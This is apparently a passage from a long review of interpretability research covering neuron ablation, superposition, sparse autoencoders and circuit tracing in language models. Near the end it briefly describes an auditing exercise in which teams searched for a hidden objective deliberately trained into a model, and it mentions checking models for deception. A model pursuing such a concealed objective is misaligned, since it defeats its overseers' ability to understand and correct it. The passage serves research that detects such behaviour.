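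They also found that networks that had memorised their training examples depended more on single units. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, failed sooner as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new photographs withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. The researchers suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing a unit at random is more likely to destroy something the network needs.

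However, the index measures selectivity for classes, and Morcos and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for features. A curve detector would score low because curves appear in photographs of almost everything.

A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that average accuracy hides damage to single classes. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. The average changes little because, with 365 equally common classes, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers it by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

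Selective units tended to cause more of this class-specific damage, but the link was not strong. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reviews the same line of work and finds the effects unconvincing. It gives an average loss of about 8 per cent for the affected class, and 50 per cent in one extreme case.

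Removing units from a trained network also can't show whether the network had to develop selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study by Leavitt and Morcos that penalised class selectivity during training. The networks didn't need selectivity to perform well, and in some cases it made them worse. So a bed unit can matter in a network that has one, even though another network can recognise bedrooms without it.

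### When the neuron axes are special

When concepts line up with neurons, it is probably because the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes a privileged basis, as it did in the earlier network of two tanh units. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, has the same effect. It turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, to (√2, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

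Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which changes of axes ReLU permits. They looked for invertible matrices **A** for which some matrix **B** satisfies

ReLU(**Ax**) = **B** ReLU(**x**)

for every **x**. If such a **B** exists, the next layer can compensate for **A** and the network computes the same thing as before. The only solutions reorder the neurons or multiply each one by a positive number. Both leave the neuron axes where they were, apart from swapping them.

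Godfrey and colleagues then repeated the rotation experiment on networks with and without a ReLU at the point they tested. Rotation reduced the number of units that matched concepts in the networks with ReLU but not in those without it, and in one network without ReLU the number increased. This supports the explanation, though the networks without ReLU also had far fewer matching units before rotation.

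The same reasoning distinguishes a transformer's MLP neurons from its residual stream. The MLP applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately. The layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's output. The stream's individual coordinates should therefore have no special meaning.

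In practice the stream's coordinates are not quite so arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 1,280 coordinates in its stream and found extreme values concentrated in 20 to 60 of them in a typical layer. A random rotation would have spread these values out. But models trained with random rotations built into every read and write performed just as well, so the special coordinates were not needed for performance. They suspect the cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update for each weight separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains that rotating a network's parameters, training it and rotating them back gives the same model under plain gradient descent, but a different one under Adam.

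A privileged basis is only a reason to look at neurons first. It doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents a single feature, since the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts also lies on a privileged axis.

### Two hundred neurons for subject and verb

By the early 2020s, many researchers had given up on explaining language models through their neurons because so many were polysemantic. They turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. One argument for SAEs was that they gave much smaller circuits than neurons did. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give equally small circuits if researchers measure them in the right place and choose them in the right way.

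Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. Given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". The score *m* is the model's logit for the correct verb minus its logit for the wrong one, averaged over sentences, where a logit is the raw score a model assigns to a possible next token. To test a circuit *C*, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activity and let the rest of the model run. They used two measures:

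Faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

Completeness = [*m*(*M* without *C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

*M* is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with all the neurons fixed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose *m* is 5 for the whole model, 1 with all the neurons fixed, 4.6 with only the circuit working and 1.2 with everything except the circuit working. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9, and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

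Both measures are necessary because a network may contain two groups of neurons that can each do the same job alone. A circuit containing only one group would then have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness would also be 1, which shows that the other group is missing.

The first change was where to measure. An MLP computes its neurons' activations **h**, then multiplies them by a matrix, the down-projection, to get the output that it adds to the residual stream:

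**m** = **W**down **h**

Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of **m** as the neurons. But a single active neuron adds a multiple of one column of **W**down to **m**, which usually changes every coordinate, so its contribution can look like it comes from thousands of coordinates. The activations **h** come straight after the nonlinearity and, unlike **m**, have a privileged basis. Using **h** instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness and completeness, and removed most of SAEs' advantage.

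The second change was in how researchers choose the neurons. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so researchers give each neuron an attribution score that estimates its effect, then select those with the highest scores. A common method, integrated gradients, compares each sentence with a version that has the other grammatical number. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activity, Δ*v*, by the average slope of *m* as the activity moves from one value to the other. Arora and colleagues averaged the slope over ten steps, each of which requires a backward pass through the network. The estimates can be noisy in deep models.

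Their alternative, RelP, needs only one pass. For scoring purposes, it freezes the model's nonlinear parts at the values they take for the sentence in question, then calculates

score = Δ*v* × ∂*m*/∂*v*

The MLPs in this model multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so multiplying the gradient by the input counts their product twice. If both quantities equal *x*, their product at *x* = 3 is 9, but the slope times the input is 6 × 3 = 18. RelP halves the gradient at such products so that the scores add up correctly. The frozen model is used only to choose the neurons, and the tests are run on the original model.

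With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE features. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 others. They counted a neuron separately at each word, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. In two models from another family, Gemma 2, activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and came close to SAEs.

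### Causal neurons with several meanings

The circuit's sparsity doesn't show that each of these 200 neurons means only one thing. A circuit is sparse if few neurons affect the verb in these sentences, but whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on everything that makes it fire, in any text. A neuron that responds to plural subjects, car parts and French recipes could still work very well in the circuit, because the test sentences contain no recipes.

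Some of this mixing shows in the neurons' activity on other text. Llama's neurons can have positive or negative activations, and Arora and colleagues looked at what produces each.

| Layer and neuron | Strongly positive for | Strongly negative for |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 4140 | Plural nouns in several languages | Not described |
| 19, 12056 | Mostly plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese | Plural subjects in English |
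| 30, 13476 | The end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" | Plural nouns and verbs in other languages |
| 30, 11158 | The English word "it" | Various Russian nouns and pronouns |

The first neuron in the table is about as easy to interpret as a curve detector. The others are less strange than the neuron for cats and cars, since most have some connection with grammatical number, but nobody would guess the entries on one side of the table from those on the other. In a separate study of addition, the neuron whose attribution best identified sums ending in 1 had an automatically generated description about the word "and" before lists. The description may be poor, but it would not have led anyone to the neuron's role in arithmetic.

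Neurons with one clear meaning may also be rare in other kinds of network. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) used records from a hospital emergency department to examine a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Fewer than 1 per cent of its neurons were significantly informative about a particular diagnosis and selective for it. The neurons could still be selective for something other than diagnoses, which the study did not test.

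The ablation method also makes the agreement circuit look more self-sufficient than it is. Fixing the other neurons at their averages preserves what all the sentences have in common, such as being in English and needing a verb next, and it leaves the attention heads working. The 200 neurons account for the choice between a singular and a plural verb when this shared information and the attention heads are in place.

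### One neuron in a language model

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They traced 257 neurons for this question, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

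They then took a single neuron from the "say a capital" group and scaled its activity to between zero and twice its normal level. For most of 50 such questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This result strongly supports the neuron as a unit of explanation, because the change matches the neuron's proposed role. Similarly, when MT was stimulated, the cells' preferred direction predicted which way the monkey's choices would shift.

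Other neurons have much larger effects, but those effects explain much less. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 language models and found that disabling as few as three neurons could destroy a 72-billion-parameter model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Guessing uniformly at random among 100,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only 100,000, so the damaged model must have been confidently predicting wrong tokens. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar collapse in models that handle both images and text.

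Three neurons are unlikely to contain the model's knowledge of language, even if everything it does depends on them. They are more like the transistors whose removal stopped every video game. Arora and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when the same 12 neurons appeared in their circuits for every task, at many words. They excluded these neurons because neurons that are always active explain little about any particular task.

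One neuron's effect is easier to measure in a language model than in a rat's cortex. Houweling and Brecht had to pick out a single cell's small effect from a rat's variable behaviour. A model's logits for a given text are essentially the same on every run, so an experimenter can measure even a tiny effect exactly. But the capital neuron also has more control over a choice than any known cortical cell does.

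Disabling part of a brain or network can give a misleading idea of what that part normally does. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the model often compensate, so the damage understates the head's usual contribution. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region overstates its contribution. The silencing disrupts the birds' song at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover, which suggests that the sudden change mainly upset regions downstream. The collapse after disabling three neurons could have a similar cause, since later layers suddenly receive activity unlike anything in training. Researchers could check by briefly retraining the damaged model. If it quickly regained its language ability, the three neurons were probably keeping activity in the rest of the network within its normal range.

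## Are learned features a better unit than neurons?

Most of the neurons Arora and colleagues described in the agreement circuit respond to more than one thing. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Each neuron then helps represent several features, and researchers who want units with one meaning each should look for the directions instead.

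### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features **x** into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

**h** = **Wx** and **x**′ = ReLU(**W**ᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each column of **W** is the direction of one feature. If three equally important features have to share two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so a feature active at strength 1 adds −0.5 to the reading for each of the others. ReLU removes these negative readings, so they do no harm unless several features are active together. With **b** set to zero, the results are:

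| Active features | Readings for A, B and C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and is active with probability *p*, independently of the others. The network could give two features an axis each and always guess the average, *p*, for the third. Its expected squared error would be *p*(1 − *p*). The triangle has an error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is

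3*p*²(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + 3*p*³ = 1.5*p*²(1 + *p*)

The two errors are equal when *p* is one third. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks switched abruptly from one strategy to the other as features became rarer. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

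Larger networks have far more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. How much two features interfere also depends on more than the angle between them. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) multiply the cosine of that angle by how often the two features are active together and by how strongly. If strengths are equal, two features with a cosine of −0.5 that are active together once in 10,000 tokens interfere a tenth as much as two with a cosine of 0.05 that are active together once in 100.

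A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

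### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model uses superposition, its activity at any moment is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that recovering the list is the same problem as sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied in the 1990s. They trained a program to rebuild small patches of photographs of natural scenes from as few elements as possible. The elements it learned looked like the bars and edges that excite Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells.

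A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for a model's activity vector **x** in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a strength for each feature, *fᵢ* = ReLU(**w***ᵢ* · **x** + *bᵢ*). ReLU sets most of these to zero.
2. The decoder adds up the active features' directions, which are the entries in its dictionary: **x̂** = **b** + Σ *fᵢ***d***ᵢ*. Each **d***ᵢ* has a length of 1.
3. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, |**x** − **x̂**|² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using features.

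Nobody tells the SAE what to look for. People, or another language model, name each feature afterwards from the texts that activate it.

The penalty makes the SAE slightly underestimate feature strengths. If only one feature is present, with a true strength of 1, the loss for an estimate *f* is (1 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is smallest at *f* = 1 − *λ*/2. With *λ* at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 is set to zero. Many later SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths.

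Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose an SAE over more powerful sparse coding methods, because a stronger method might find features in the activity that the model itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good at separating features.

### The first dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activity vectors from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and most closely examined a dictionary of 4,096 features. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate one of these features and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, since the SAE was trained only on activity, without information about what the later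 weights do.

A member of the team scored a total of 162 features and neurons for how well an explanation fitted, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. In an automated test, a language model used explanations to guess which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, while random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

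Less than eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature fired for the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text, and raising its strength made the model describe itself as the bridge. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest.

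### The neuron doctrine in new axes, or a population code?

These dictionaries closely resemble Barlow's theory of the brain. Very few units are active at once, as in his second dogma. Training fits the units to patterns that recur in the data, as in his third, and many are about as complex as the meaning of a word, as in his fourth. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the early neuron-by-neuron studies of artificial networks as a homage to the neuron doctrine, an approach that struggled with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A defender of the doctrine could now say that it was right to expect a code with few active, meaningful units, and that its only mistake was to identify those units with single neurons rather than learned features.

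Elhage and colleagues come close to this view. Their working definition of a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and they suggest that real networks are noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones. If so, the neuron doctrine would be true of the larger network.

But that larger network is hypothetical, and in the real one the Arabic feature is spread over many neurons. Its direction has coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 of them, and the three largest are negative. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a summary of the same work, defines features as linear combinations of neuron activations, which is also what Ebitz and Hayden mean by a coding dimension. By that definition, a feature is a population code. In Olshausen and Field's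 model each learned element stood for a neuron in the brain, whereas an SAE's units belong to a second network that researchers attach to the one they are studying.

The two readings use the same arithmetic but lead to different predictions. If features are units in Barlow's sense, there should be one correct list of them. Different searches should find the same features, the features should not break into smaller ones, and a big enough dictionary should leave little of the activity unexplained. Someone could then check a model for deception, for example, by examining every relevant entry. If a feature is only a direction that later layers use, there may be many equally good ways to divide up the same activity, and a feature's absence from one list would be weak evidence that the model lacks it. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

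### Do the same features come back?

Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and matched each feature in the first model to its closest counterpart in the second. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons. This favours features as units, although the two models had the same design and training data.

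Later work found less agreement, even between SAEs trained on the same model. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. The SAEs shared about 30 per cent of their features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappeared across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent of them or fewer. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

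Removing stable features also worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the experimenters removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for their firing less often. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or groups of related meanings.

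However, the unstable features were not random. Suppose many features lie in the same plane. Different SAEs may cover that plane with different sets of directions, none more correct than the others. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time.

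GPT-2 seems to behave similarly. The subspace occupied by one run's unstable features approximated the subspace in other runs well, and a classifier trained to pick out the unstable features of one run worked almost as well on another. But this subspace is large, with an effective size of 59 to 65 per cent of the model's dimensions. Two subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance, so the match is less striking than one between two planes. It still suggests that for some of a model's activity, the subspace is a more reliable unit than any feature in it.

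Defenders of SAEs can reply that much of the instability comes from the method. In SAEs with the original penalty, at most 0.6 per cent of features were unstable, though these SAEs explained only 83 to 86 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the main TopK version. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the features of several runs, kept the ones most likely to recur and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable and reconstructed the activity about as well.

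Reproducibility also helps check explanations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, they found almost no stable features, but automated explanations of those SAEs could still get high scores. A feature with a convincing label may therefore reflect only a pattern in the text.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also changes which features it contains. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found a single one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third puzzled them until they decoded the strings and found that it fired on those containing ordinary text. With 16,384 features, they found many more for base64. In one large dictionary, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

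Bricken and colleagues see this feature splitting as a difference in resolution. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarize that set. But these summaries do not nest neatly, because a feature in a larger dictionary can combine parts of several features from a smaller one.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries get closer to a complete set of indivisible features. They moved features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. Some only replaced features the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its reconstruction, so its dictionary was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. Many features broke down into others, such as an "Einstein" feature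 that split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If larger dictionaries add such compounds, they are not approaching a set of indivisible units. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing whichever size suits the task.

Some concepts may be impossible to isolate with any group of features. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when a group of features can pick it out by all firing together. A feature that uses ReLU fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several fire together cannot have dents or holes. If the activity for wolves lies between two clusters of activity for dogs, any group of such features that all fire for every dog will also fire for the wolves, however large the dictionary is. Zhang and colleagues add that whether a feature counts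 as polysemantic depends on human vocabulary, since the examples that activate it might form a single category we have no word for.

Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is a more troublesome fault. They found features that seemed to fire for every word beginning with a certain letter but failed to fire for particular words. A feature for "starts with S" might not fire for "short", because a separate feature for the word "short" fires instead and also represents its first letter.

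The sparsity penalty causes this misleading gap. Suppose the model's activity for "short" is **s** + **t**, where **s** is the direction for "starts with S" and **t** is whatever else is particular to the word. If both have a length of 1 and are at right angles, an SAE that uses two features has a penalty of 2*λ*. An SAE with a "short" feature that points along **s** + **t** can produce the same reconstruction with that feature alone, at a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favors the second SAE, even though its "starts with S" feature stays off for "short".

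A feature used as an alarm could work on every example a researcher tries and still miss a common special case. One remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries and makes each smaller one reconstruct the activity on its own. A general feature then has to cover its special cases, because the smaller dictionary has no specific features for them.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. Another measure is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activity. For the one-layer transformer, a dictionary with 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of the benefit the model got from its neurons, and a dictionary with 131,072 features preserved 94.5 per cent. Large models have been harder to reconstruct accurately. In 2024 Leo Gao and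 colleagues at OpenAI replaced activity in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

It is unclear whether larger dictionaries will close the gap. Gao and colleagues described the error at a given level of sparsity with the formula

*L* = *An*^(−*α*) + *B*

where *n* is the number of features. If *α* were 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger would still leave 79 per cent of the first term. It would not reduce *B* at all.

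Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted a version of this formula to 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The number of dimensions and the curvature of a layer's activity helped to predict how much the layer benefited from a larger dictionary. In tests on artificial data, more dimensions slowed the improvement as dictionaries grew, and more curvature left a larger error in the biggest dictionary. A sum of a few straight directions may be a poor description of a curved surface. But most of the layers had SAEs of too few sizes to estimate *B*, so the evidence for a permanent floor comes from only a few layers.

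The part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct also seems to matter more than its size suggests. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing the activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss several times more than a random error of the same size did. This is evidence that the missing part isn't just noise.

### Features against simple probes

An incomplete dictionary might still be the best tool for practical work. The main alternative is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled examples of the concept they want to detect.

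In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary methods on 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions where ready-made concepts should help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The SAE classifiers sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

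Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. They were trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. Linear probes were nearly perfect. A classifier that used one SAE feature could not fit even the training examples well. One that used about 20 features fit them well but did clearly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes trained on the original activity, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The team decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

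If harmful intent is one of the model's own concepts, these results are evidence against the dictionary being a list of those concepts. But harmful intent might instead be a human category that the model represents in several pieces. The results do not favour neurons as the unit, since a probe's weights also define a direction across many neurons.

Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that such tests use SAEs for the wrong task. A probe can find only concepts that someone has already thought of and collected examples for, while an SAE can find concepts that nobody was looking for, such as base64 strings that contain ordinary text. However, discovery is harder to score than detection. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams tried to find a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and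 the team with neither failed. Some of the successful teams used SAE features, but they could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the features contributed.

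## What do circuits explain that lists of features do not?

Suppose an SAE shows that features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin are all active when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have worked out the state and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions about Dallas and capitals, with the Texas feature active but unused. The list of features is the same in both cases, but a circuit distinguishes them because it specifies which units act on which.

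Circuits are Sherringtonian in form, but their units can be attention heads or features as well as neurons. A circuit of features has Sherringtonian connections between population codes, much like the small circuits Langdon and Engel inferred.

### Why the wiring is not enough

An artificial network's weights give its complete wiring, but the microprocessor study shows that a complete wiring diagram can leave much unexplained. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had a diagram of all 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to simulate the chip running its games. An algorithm that grouped the transistors by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type. The groups reflected real patterns in the layout but did not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

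When Jonas and Kording recorded the activity of the chip's transistors, they found a few that were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six dimensions, some dimensions tracked the chip's clock and another tracked the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real variables in the chip, but knowing them doesn't explain how it adds two numbers.

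Engineers explain the chip with modules, such as registers that hold numbers and adders that combine them. They know each module's inputs, function and outputs, and they can usually ignore individual transistors. A good circuit explanation of a language model needs modules like these. Jonas and Kording also point out that their lesions would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers try to create similar conditions by choosing very narrow tasks.

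### A circuit for choosing a name

One such task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, with three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before and record where.
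2. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads pay less attention to "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

They found these heads by working backward from the output with path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sent along one path with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If this reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", the path had carried useful information. They found three name movers this way, then four heads that influenced where the name movers attended, then the heads that supplied information to those four.

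The circuit also predicts a mistake. If the model rejects whichever name is repeated, mentioning Mary twice should make it more likely to choose John. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary, the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. Inserting a sentence about John did not have this effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

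With all the other heads fixed at their average activity, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. It did worse on a strict test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checks whether both change equally. A search for the sets of heads that produce the largest gap found some whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart, when the model's original preference was only 3.56. The circuit also does not explain what the MLPs do, although the model could not do the task without those after the first layer.

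### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads started copying the name. The experimenters called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the removal. The monkeys with a silenced LIP recovered over hundreds of trials, whereas GPT-2 compensated within a single run and without any change to its weights, so the trained network must already have had the ability to compensate.

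Self-repair makes ablation misleading. Suppose the name movers add 3 logits to the right answer, and the backups add 2.8, but only when the name movers are missing. Removing the name movers lowers the right answer's logit by 0.2 and removing the backups doesn't change it, so someone who removed one group at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Removing both lowers the logit by 3. Path patching avoids this problem for the name movers, because it measures what they send to the output while holding the other heads' outputs fixed.

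Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup parts.

### Tracing one answer through features

An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of whole heads is coarse. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build circuits from features instead, for one prompt at a time. They call the result an attribution graph and construct it as follows:

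1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder imitates what the MLPs do to their input. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.
2. They replace the MLPs with these features. For the chosen prompt, they hold the attention patterns at their original values and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The replacement then gives exactly the same answer as the original model.
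3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is simply *aₛwₛₜ*, the activity of *s* multiplied by a weight.
4. They discard the features and connections with little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.
5. They change features in the original model to test what the graph predicts.

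For example, suppose a "say Austin" feature needs a total input above 1 to activate. It receives 0.9 from "Texas", 0.7 from "say a capital" and −0.2 from everything else, for a total of 1.4. The graph predicts that removing "Texas" would leave 0.5 and switch the feature off.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it answers the question about Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and the two paths meet at "say Austin". When the researchers inhibited "Dallas", "Texas" weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered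 "Sacramento".

So the model does work out the state. But the graph has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well, so the model also uses the memorised shortcut. Arora and colleagues later found similar steps using neurons, which makes this case better evidence for circuits than for using features as the units of circuits.

Connections can also explain why a feature exists. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 combined with a number ending in 9. This feature is an intermediate step that activates a feature for answers ending in 5, though Ameisen and colleagues, working from examples of text, at first misread it as a feature for those answers. The network needs a step like this because a unit that adds its inputs and applies a cut-off cannot fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also firing for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Both pairs of sums use the same four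 numbers and so give the same total input, which means that if both sums in the first pair pass the cut-off, at least one in the second must too.

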